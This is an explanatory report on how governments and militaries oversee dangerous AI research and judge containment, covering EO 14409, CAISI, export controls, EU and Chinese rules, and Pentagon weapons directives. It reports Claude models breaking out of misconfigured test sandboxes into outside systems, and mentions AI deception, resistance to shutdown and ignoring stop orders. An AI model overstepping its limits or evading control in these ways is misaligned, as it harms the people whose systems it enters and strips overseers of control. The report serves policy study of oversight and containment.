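# Government and military oversight of dangerous AI research, and who can judge whether a system can be contained

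## What does it mean to oversee dangerous AI research and to contain a system?

Overseeing dangerous AI research means deciding which AI systems people may build, under what conditions they may test them, who may use them, and when a system must be switched off. AI companies do much of this themselves. Governments have also become involved, in the United States mainly through the Commerce Department, the National Security Agency and the Pentagon. The research counts as dangerous because the system under study could do serious harm, such as by breaking into computer networks or helping someone develop a biological weapon. Containing such a system means keeping its effects within limits its operators set, whatever the system tries to do.

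### From training run to agent

Overseers worry most about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models instead of writing their behaviour by hand. They start with a neural network, a very large web of simple computing units, and feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, images and sound. When the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units. This first stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by 29 governments. Developers then refine the model by training it on smaller, better-chosen datasets and rewarding the outputs they prefer.

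Training produces a long list of numbers, the connection strengths, which the field calls weights and which can be stored in a file. Running the trained model to produce outputs or actions is called inference. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computers can do this, including someone who stole the copy. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Others keep the file and let customers send requests to the company's own machines.

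A model by itself only turns inputs into outputs. It becomes an agent when developers wrap it in software, called scaffolding, that connects it to tools such as a browser or a command line, feeds the results back in, and repeats the cycle over many steps towards a goal. The same model can be harmless in a chat window but formidable with a week of computing time and a server password. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) therefore warns that test results may depend heavily on how the testers set the system up.

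### Capability, alignment and containment

Capability is what a system can do. A system is aligned if it tends to pursue the goals its developer or operator intended, and misaligned if it tends to pursue others. Containment concerns what a system can bring about given the barriers around it. Those barriers include sandboxes (closed computing environments meant to isolate a system during testing), limits on its accounts and permissions, and people who watch it.

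An AI system can become misaligned without anyone meaning harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Training had rewarded both reaching that spot and collecting the coin, and the agent had learned the wrong goal.

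An invented example shows that a system can have one of these properties without another. A water company tests an agent that looks for faults in the software running its pumps. In a thousand trials, the agent does what the engineers ask and stops when they tell it to, so it passes the alignment test. The engineers then ask it to open every valve it can reach, meaning the valves on their test bench. But a contractor has left the bench connected to the live network, and the agent opens valves in three towns. Containment fails even though the agent follows its instructions. Now suppose a saboteur had trained the agent to flood towns, but the bench was not connected to anything. The agent would fail any sound alignment test, but it could not flood the towns. A model that could not operate a valve would have done no harm on either bench, and testing it would not have shown the engineers that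 the first bench was connected to the live network.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses much the same division to explain loss of control, which means a system operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. This requires a system with enough capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and an environment that gives it the opportunity. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, advise policymakers to work on the environment, because researchers still understand capabilities and propensities too poorly to rely on them. That seems sensible as a starting point, but whether a barrier holds still depends partly on the system's capability, so a sandbox that stops one model may not stop its successor.

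Real events are less clear-cut than the water company example. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during tests of hacking skill. The instructions told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. At first sight this resembles the case of the contractor's cable. According to the critic Nathan Calvin, whose complaints the blogger thezvi relays in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic blamed the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals in a letter to Congress, which it later walked back. In late August the company also pointed to the model. A Japanese trade-press report, ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), describes two tendencies that Anthropic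 thought might have contributed: explaining away evidence that contradicted a first assumption, and recklessness about actions that could do real damage. A better sandbox is enough if only the barrier failed, but a reckless model also needs retraining.

Developers' own safety arguments depend on all of these properties at once. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company would be at least somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if it were wrong about that. Reviewers from the evaluation group METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). That judgment probably won't hold for long,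 since capability is what developers are working hardest to increase.

### Five decisions

An overseer may have to decide whether to allow a system to be developed, tested, released, or used by armed forces, and whether to shut it down in an emergency. Each of these decisions can be too strict or too lenient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma" because rules that come too early may be useless or harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

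An overseer deciding whether to allow development has no system to test, and must rely on forecasts based on what the previous model could do, how much computing power and what data the developers plan to use, and how well they guard their weights. These forecasts are weak because developers cannot always predict what behaviours training will produce. If the overseer wrongly approves development, the result is a file that thieves can copy and that the developer can use internally before any outsider has examined it. Wrongly refusing loses whatever the system would have contributed to medicine or defence, and may simply let a less careful developer take the lead. The overseer could also approve development with conditions, such as requiring developers to filter dangerous material out of the training data. Research cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that this filtering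 can keep a model from acquiring knowledge of biological threats.

Allowing a test can sometimes be the riskier choice, because the test itself may cause an accident. To learn whether a model can break into networks, testers have to let it try, and they commonly switch off its safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The overseer therefore needs evidence about the sandbox where the test runs before there is good evidence about the model. This includes who checked the sandbox, whether anyone tried to break out of it, and who is watching the test. But how strong the sandbox must be depends on how capable the model is, which is what the test is supposed to reveal. If the overseer wrongly forbids the test, the people who decide on release will have to guess what the model can do.

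Useful evidence for deciding whether to release a model includes capability evaluations, which test what it can do, and red-teaming, in which people or programs play the adversary to find faults. The overseer also needs to know how well the safeguards withstand jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around them. How a model is released matters as much as the model itself. A company that keeps the weights can still withdraw the model or tighten its safeguards later, but nobody can recall weights once they are public, and users can remove the safeguards. Casper and Mindermann therefore want developers to retrain a model for harm and test what it can do before publishing its weights. Refusing a release deprives researchers and small firms of a tool, and defenders of help in finding flaws in their software before attackers do. Refusal may also delay the spread of a capability only briefly.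 Casper and Mindermann put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, so a capability that one company withholds could appear elsewhere within a year.

Fielding a military system requires evidence about a particular mission. Engineers in defence and other hazardous industries present such evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. A drone that recognises vehicles on a test range in summer may not recognise them in snow or among enemy decoys, so the evidence has to come from conditions like those of use and from the crews who will operate the system. A mistaken approval can kill civilians or friendly troops, or start a fight that no commander ordered. But soldiers are also endangered if a system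 is mistakenly refused, because they take risks that a machine could have taken for them, possibly against an opponent who did field one.

Emergency shutdown differs from the rest because the system is already running, and waiting means letting it continue. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response, and they warn that containment may fail if a system gains control over significant resources before anyone notices. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale from level 0, normal operation, to level 5. At level 1, warning signs such as deception or resistance to shutdown appear only in research settings. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. By level 4 such incidents are widespread and there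 is measurable harm or evidence of strategic concealment. At level 5 corrective measures no longer work, so whoever has the authority to shut a system down must act earlier, on evidence that will look weak afterwards if nothing terrible happened. A false alarm can take down services that hospitals or banks depend on and make the next alarm easier to ignore, but the harm from failing to act in time may be impossible to undo.

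Loss of control is harder to detect because people disagree about what it is. Stix and colleagues quote a US bill that counts a system operating beyond its designers' intended scope as a loss-of-control scenario. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The four Claude incidents would probably meet the bill's definition but clearly not the report's.

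### Monitoring, kill switches and kill code

Monitoring is automated or human review of what a system does, meant to catch harmful acts in time. It can't stop those acts by itself, and it can miss them for months. One of the four Claude incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August.

A kill switch is a way to stop a system on machines that its operator controls, for instance by cutting the power, ending the program or revoking its accounts. Telling an agent to stop is different, because the agent may not obey. Li, Feng and Sun (2026) argue in *Position* that aligned behaviour does not guarantee that a deployed agent will obey a stop order. Kill code is an instruction or program that disables software wherever it runs, including on other people's machines. Developers can build it in or try to send it later.

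At the water company, monitoring means that an engineer watches for valve commands leaving the test bench, and the kill switch is the plug. Neither helps once a copy of the agent is running on a stranger's computer. To stop that copy, the company would need kill code built into the agent, and the stranger would have strong reason to remove it.

A single program can serve as both a monitor and a kill switch. ITmedia reports that, after the incidents, Anthropic installed a program that detects attempts to leave the test environment, blocks them before they take effect, ends the test and alerts a person.

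### Why a verdict can lapse

Nobody can say whether an AI model is safe to contain until the barriers and the operators are specified. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) says of safety in general that assessors cannot judge an AI system apart from its surroundings and context of use, and that later changes invalidate the evidence they gathered. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, demonstrations of control-undermining capabilities are also specific to a particular model, scaffold, environment, task and budget.

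The system changes when its developer releases a new version, adds a tool or allows it more computing time. Even when the weights stay the same, users sometimes discover abilities the model already had. Barriers change when someone edits a network setting or finds a flaw in the software that isolates the sandbox. Operators change when experienced staff leave, a contractor takes over the testing, or the people who read the alerts get used to dismissing them. The same outside partner had built all four of the evaluations in which Claude got out, and a careful study of Claude in a properly closed sandbox would have revealed nothing about that partner's configuration.

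Safety engineers normally maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system's retirement. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI developers for instead arguing at deployment that tests found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their design, and that a test flight without a crash is only part of the case. The criticism is fair, but AI developers cannot yet reliably explain why a model produces a given output, let alone design the fault out, so they rely on tests more than engine designers do.

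*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rated the plausibility of loss of control as weak on present evidence, but attributed this rating to immature testing rather than low risk. An overseer who approves a system on such evidence would be wise to record which version, tools, barriers and staff the approval covers, and which changes would reopen it.

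## Which agencies supervise civilian AI research, and what can they compel?

No US federal agency has a standing power to inspect a private developer's sandbox or forbid an experiment in it. Government supervision of frontier AI depends mostly on companies' consent. Companies let a small testing centre at the Commerce Department try their models. Since June 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's code-breaking and electronic intelligence agency, has also been responsible for deciding which models need closer examination. Officials can compel companies in some ways under older laws on exports, secrets and purchasing, which Congress did not write with AI in mind.

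### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. Much of it concerns defending government networks and other vital systems against AI-assisted hacking. Section 3 gives the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, 60 days to build a scheme for examining new AI models. The Treasury was not a leader on AI policy until April, according to Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from an organisation that places technical experts in government. That month, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called in the heads of the largest banks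 the same day.

The first clause calls for a classified benchmarking process, in which testers score models on a fixed set of tasks. The process is intended to measure "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order doesn't define that term more fully. The Director of the NSA decides whether a model meets the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and Pentagon officials. Officials share the assessment with the developer "as appropriate", so presumably some developers will never see theirs.

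A developer cannot opt out of this step. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." In practice the NSA would need a company's cooperation to test an unreleased model thoroughly, though it can test a released one like any other customer. The order attaches no duties to the label, but a closing provision rules out any right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer who thinks the NSA has scored its model wrongly has no obvious way to challenge the score.

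It is also unclear how often the NSA will use the label. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, wrote that the scheme should apply only to a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not to routine version updates, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). The order contains no such limit. Small updates can add up to a large change, and nobody has explained publicly which update in a series would trigger the NSA's involvement.

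A developer who takes part can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. It can then give agencies access for up to 30 days (an earlier draft had 90) before the date on which it plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". Those partners may get the model well before the public does, although news reports have often described the 30 days as coming before public release. The order makes this access subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Those conditions matter because a federal store of model details and threat data could itself attract attackers, as the Congressional Research Service warns.

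The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos, which it first shared with about 150 organisations so that they could repair software before attackers had a comparable tool. A few weeks' head start could greatly help a bank or a hospital network. But the order has no criteria for choosing partners beyond the general aims of innovation and protecting critical infrastructure, and early access to the best model is worth money. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, feared "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

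The last clause stops officials from treating section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, but it limits only that section. Another provision leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, to restrict two Anthropic models.

All the testing in the order measures how well a model can attack computers. This is partly relevant to containment, because a sandbox is made of software and a model that is good at finding software flaws has a better chance of getting out. But the score doesn't show whether the model is inclined to try, or whether the developer has set up the sandbox properly. Even a perfect measurement of Claude's hacking skill would not have shown the NSA the misconfiguration behind Anthropic's four incidents. The benchmark also leaves out help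 with biological or chemical weapons. The government's 30 days are likely to come late in development, after the developer has trained the model and perhaps used it internally for some time.

### What is public about the framework

The White House finished the framework by its deadline, around 1 August. An official confirmed this but would not describe the contents, say who had seen them or give a starting date, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three unnamed sources who expected only participating companies to get the details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers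 and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

According to leaked details in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, the framework covers proprietary models with the best cyber capabilities but not open models. This looks like a serious gap, since a capability that triggers a review in a closed model could soon appear in an open one. However, many of the best open models come from Chinese companies, which are unlikely to volunteer them to the NSA, and the agency can download those models once they are released.

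Accounts differ on how much say the companies had. Campus Technology cites a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented jointly on a draft. They reportedly won the freedom to keep running A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product, without government interference. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, published just before officials briefed the industry, says the same companies were still waiting to see the details. Both accounts could be true if the companies saw an early draft but not the final text. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations government testers were already running.

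There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret. A published set of hacking tasks would help attackers judge and improve their own tools, and models learn to do well on tests that circulate widely. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale AI, a company that makes such tests, gave the second reason for withholding the data for a chemistry benchmark it developed with the Commerce Department's testers. But these reasons don't justify hiding the rules on which models qualify, who decides, and what follows a bad result. Five Democratic senators asked about such rules on 3 August. They also asked whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal, and requested an unclassified answer within 30 days.

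Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, adds that the order requires no unclassified summaries for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. By contrast, officials who approve drugs or check vehicle safety use published criteria and leave records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. The Cato Institute (2026) similarly criticises hidden criteria and undisclosed partners.

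Some critics doubt that the scheme is voluntary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the June export restrictions turned every later request into an implied threat. On 26 June, OpenAI offered its new GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a wide release. These events support the Center's reading, although a company might also comply because it shares the government's worry or wants its contracts.

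### CAISI and its agreements

Civilian testing began earlier and covers more than hacking. The Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Under President Trump, it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered officials to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced.

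CAISI has agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024 and have since renegotiated them, while Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI said then that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where evaluators can presumably use questions that would themselves reveal secrets. Experts from other agencies contribute through TRAINS, a taskforce on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

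The agreements give CAISI no power to make a developer hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault. In its announcement, CAISI promises at most "voluntary product improvements". The five companies did not include Meta or any Chinese developer, though CAISI has tested Chinese models such as DeepSeek's after release. Under Executive Order 14409, NIST is only one of the bodies that the lead agencies must consult.

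CAISI is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In November the head of NIST was filling in as its director, because one director had left within days of starting and the next within months. Two former officials told the news agency that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will lead staff to soften findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others hope that being closer to the President will bring the centre more attention and money.

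In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tests while agencies put the new order into effect, though testing was to continue inside government. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, which Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises. The instruction came amid concern about the misuse of advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That concern has some merit, since a report that ranks models by their skill at attack could help a criminal choose one, and it might show a foreign government what American testers can detect. Rivalry within the administration may also have played a part. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who gave the instruction, and the Journal described the new order as a win for him and Bessent. Some officials complained that the order assigned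 CAISI's existing work to a new group.

The instruction drew several objections. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from the office of Senator Budd, a Republican, praised the centre for publicly comparing Chinese and American models and publishing research on security vulnerabilities. Customers choosing between those models lose an independent comparison if the reports stop. Hickok calls the instruction censorship of a civilian agency whose work is meant to be public-facing. OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, had asked the government to strengthen the centre only days earlier. The main loss for people outside government is that they can no longer check a developer's account of its own model against CAISI's, or find out whether the developer acted on a bad result.

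The centre has continued to publish methods. In November it asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the help a model gives a user beyond what that person could already do (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). On 16 October it issued ten voluntary practices with the NSA and CISA for "control incidents", in which an agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that break the limits its operator set. These practices are the closest thing to official American advice on containment.

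NIST, the NSA and CISA advise operators to give agents as little access as the task allows and let them reach only approved network addresses, through a monitored gateway, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Operators should place "canaries", which are tripwires that reveal an agent outside its bounds, and have people and other AI systems attack the controls before relying on them. They should also have a shutdown policy in place in case monitoring fails. After an incident, they should check every layer of containment before restarting the agent. They should report both incidents and near misses to CAISI and the NSA. The advice draws partly on CAISI's own experience of running secure tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. It is sensible, but companies are not required to follow it.

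The administration has not decided what role it wants. In October, President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do about AI and to review how companies report incidents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Its report should arrive around the start of February 2027.

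### The powers in reserve

Export control is the tool with the longest reach. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, and sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. The bureau's work on AI used to concern chips and the machines that make them. Now that Commerce has applied the same rules to particular models, Horizon expects that the bureau could take on a larger role. But export control doesn't cover most domestic activity, including training runs and internal tests by American staff. It also generally doesn't cover published software, so officials would have to act before a developer posted a model's weights.

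Under the 2009 executive order on classification, officials can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. The NSA can therefore classify its benchmark and the resulting scores, but not a model that a company trained with its own money, unless the company did the work for the government. Congress made an exception for certain information about nuclear weapons, which is secret from the moment it comes into existence, whoever produces it, but there is no such law for AI.

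The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets a defence agency ask the Patent Office for a secrecy order forbidding a private applicant from disclosing an invention. An inventor who disobeys can lose the patent and go to prison. But the law depends on someone applying for a patent, and AI companies usually protect their weights and training methods as trade secrets. Secrecy orders also restrict disclosure, so they would do little to stop a company from running a dangerous model on its own machines.

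Contracts are the most flexible of these tools. A department can make testing or security a condition of purchase, and if joining the framework became a condition of federal business, the leading developers might have little choice but to join. However, purchasing power may not always favour caution. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic, which had wanted tighter limits than the government did, sued. Purchasing power also gives the government little influence over a company that doesn't need its money.

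Other laws fill some of the gaps. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute on industrial supply, to require developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump rescinded that order on his first day back in office. In Executive Order 14409, he told prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. But the main computer-crime statute requires intent or knowledge, so it is a poor fit for a company whose AI agent broke into a computer without being told to. California has gone further than the federal government. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report certain critical incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days.

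Even together, these laws don't let an official check a company's sandbox before a dangerous test begins. Some members of Congress have proposed a new regulator with stronger powers.

### When the NSA asked to see academic papers first

The NSA has tried to review civilian software research before. In the 1970s, university researchers began to publish strong methods of encryption, a subject governments had largely kept to themselves. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford described public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate in secret without first agreeing on a secret key. The NSA had reason to worry, because its work depends on reading other countries' messages.

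The first attempts to control cryptography relied on compulsion. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private individual, warned the engineers' association IEEE that presenting cryptography papers at international meetings could break the arms export rules. In 1978 the Patent Office, at the NSA's request, imposed secrecy orders on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and a voice scrambler by a group of private inventors. Both orders caused protests, and officials withdrew them within months. That year, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the arms export rules were unconstitutional where they stopped private scientists from publishing cryptographic ideas.

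The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, then sought an agreement with the universities. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended a voluntary scheme in which authors would send their manuscripts to the NSA and could refuse any changes it requested. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary restraint would damage research. In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, urged scientists in other fields to accept something similar before Congress imposed it. That autumn a National Academy of Sciences panel replied that the country gained more from open university research than from broad controls on it.

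Some authors submitted papers for review, but the arrangement faded and Congress never made it compulsory. In 1985 President Reagan adopted a policy that federally funded basic research should stay unrestricted as far as possible and should be classified where security required control. Export controls lasted longest and hampered sales of encryption products until the government relaxed the rules in 2000.

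The 1981 scheme resembles the one in Executive Order 14409, since in both the NSA asks for voluntary review before release. But in 1981 the NSA had to persuade scattered academics who had a strong claim to free speech and little need for its goodwill. It now deals with a few companies that sell to the government and have seen the government restrict a competitor, so I expect them to take part in voluntary review more reliably than professors did.

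The academics also look right in hindsight, because online banking and shopping came to depend on the kind of encryption they published. That is weak evidence about AI models that can attack computers, because a paper on encryption could not break into anything by itself.

### Britain, China and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, cannot require developers to hand over models, and neither can CAISI. Developers give the institute early access voluntarily. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's, according to Associated Press figures, and it has published test results, including on how well models can copy themselves to other machines. It may depend on Washington for access to some American models. Axios could not establish whether foreign governments can be trusted partners under the American framework.

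China compels more, though largely for a different purpose. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Much of the testing concerns political and other forbidden content, though official guidance has also begun to cover loss of control. The 2023 rules exempt models that companies or institutes develop and use without offering them to the public in China, so a dangerous laboratory experiment can avoid this particular check.

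The European Union has the broadest written powers over frontier models. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require changes and ultimately have a model withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

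Even so, the Act generally exempts research and testing done before a system or model reaches the market. It also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds them, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The Act leaves supervision of these systems to national governments and whatever other law binds them. A military system comes under the Act if someone also uses it for policing or other civilian work.

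## How does a military check the autonomous systems it builds for itself?

Armed forces mostly check their own weapons. In the United States, the main rule for autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy from 2012. Its latest public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Secretary of Defense can change the directive without a vote in Congress because it is not a statute. President Trump ordered a rewrite in June 2026, due by 3 September, but no new version was public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to how the checks work.

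### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and could override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has chosen. For example, a missile might home in on a ship the operator picked. The operator can also choose a group of targets, but it must be a particular one, such as a single flotilla. A weapon told to attack any tank of a certain model counts as autonomous, because it selects the target itself.

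The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that these definitions depend on who picks the target, not on how sophisticated the software is. A decades-old naval gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles is therefore autonomous, but a drone with advanced AI is not if it waits for a person to choose each target.

American policy requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and the judgment can come well before the weapon fires. For example, a commander might study an area, decide that only enemy vehicles are there, and release a weapon that then acts alone. Many people believe the policy requires a "human in the loop" for every strike, but that phrase does not appear in it, according to *DOD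 Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

### Testing, stopping and retesting

The Pentagon must test every weapon the directive covers in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts and fights back. The tests must give enough confidence that the weapon will finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The controls must show operators what the system is doing and give them a clear procedure for switching its functions off.

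Either an operator can stop the weapon or the weapon can stop itself. Self-stopping matters most when an enemy jams the radio link, and jamming is one of the main reasons for building autonomous weapons. But it works only if the software detects that something is wrong, and a drone with faulty navigation may not detect that it has left its area. Anthropic suspected that Claude's tendency to explain away contrary evidence contributed to its escapes from test environments. A weapon with the same tendency might keep operating for too long.

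The directive calls for reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than to the lowest possible level, and gives no figure. Some such wording is unavoidable, because a weapon with the lowest possible risk would never fire and so would be useless. But it leaves the department that wants the weapon to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Testers mostly look for unintended engagements, meaning force used against people or things that commanders did not mean to attack. They must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". This could include a system finding ways around its operators' controls, but the directive has no specific test for that.

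Its rules on retesting are stronger. After a system's first operational tests, changes to it must be tested further as the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, directs. The testers check that critical safety features still work and look for new "operating states", conditions the system could not be in before. If a change affects how the system moves from one state to another, they may have to test the whole system again. The Congressional Research Service reads these rules as covering changes that come from machine learning. The military service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes on the battlefield that call for new tests. On paper, these rules deal well with the problem that a safety finding no longer holds when the system or its surroundings change.

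### Who has to approve

Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review before formal development and another before fielding, and three top officials must approve the weapon each time. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in the first review and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment in the second.

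At the first review there is usually no finished weapon, so officials mostly examine plans. They verify that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that there is a plan for testing. Lawyers must have completed a preliminary review. By the second review, officials should have test results and trained crews to examine. They must also verify that someone will monitor the weapon in use and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The lawyers then finish their review. Britain and other parties to the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must conduct a similar legal review of new weapons under its Article 36.

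A weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially after the officials review it.

Many weapons must be tested but are exempt from the senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones, as long as an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects. The exemption for defensive weapons has a good reason, since a missile may hit a ship before anyone can approve shooting it down. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers, are also exempt.

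Any of the four officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. However, the waiver covers only the review, so the separate testing rules should still apply.

Everyone in this process works for the Pentagon. A working group advises the senior officials. It includes testers and lawyers who may well object to a weapon, but all its members must be federal employees or serving members of the armed forces.

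### What the directive leaves out

The directive lists its exemptions near the beginning, and the first is "Autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". It gives no reason for this. Its drafters may have thought that cyber operations already had their own chain of approval, or that limits on the area of an attack made more sense for missiles than for software. The directive does cover other kinds of non-kinetic force, so its testing rules apply to an autonomous jammer on a truck but not to an autonomous hacking program.

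The list also excludes unarmed vehicles and any system that is not a weapon. The directive therefore does not require the Pentagon to test most autonomous software that is not attached to a weapon, to make sure it can be stopped, or to retest it after it changes. Other rules may still apply. For example, Air Force lawyers review cyber tools. But the legal review covers whether using a tool would be lawful, and a lawful tool can still spread to machines its operators did not intend to reach.

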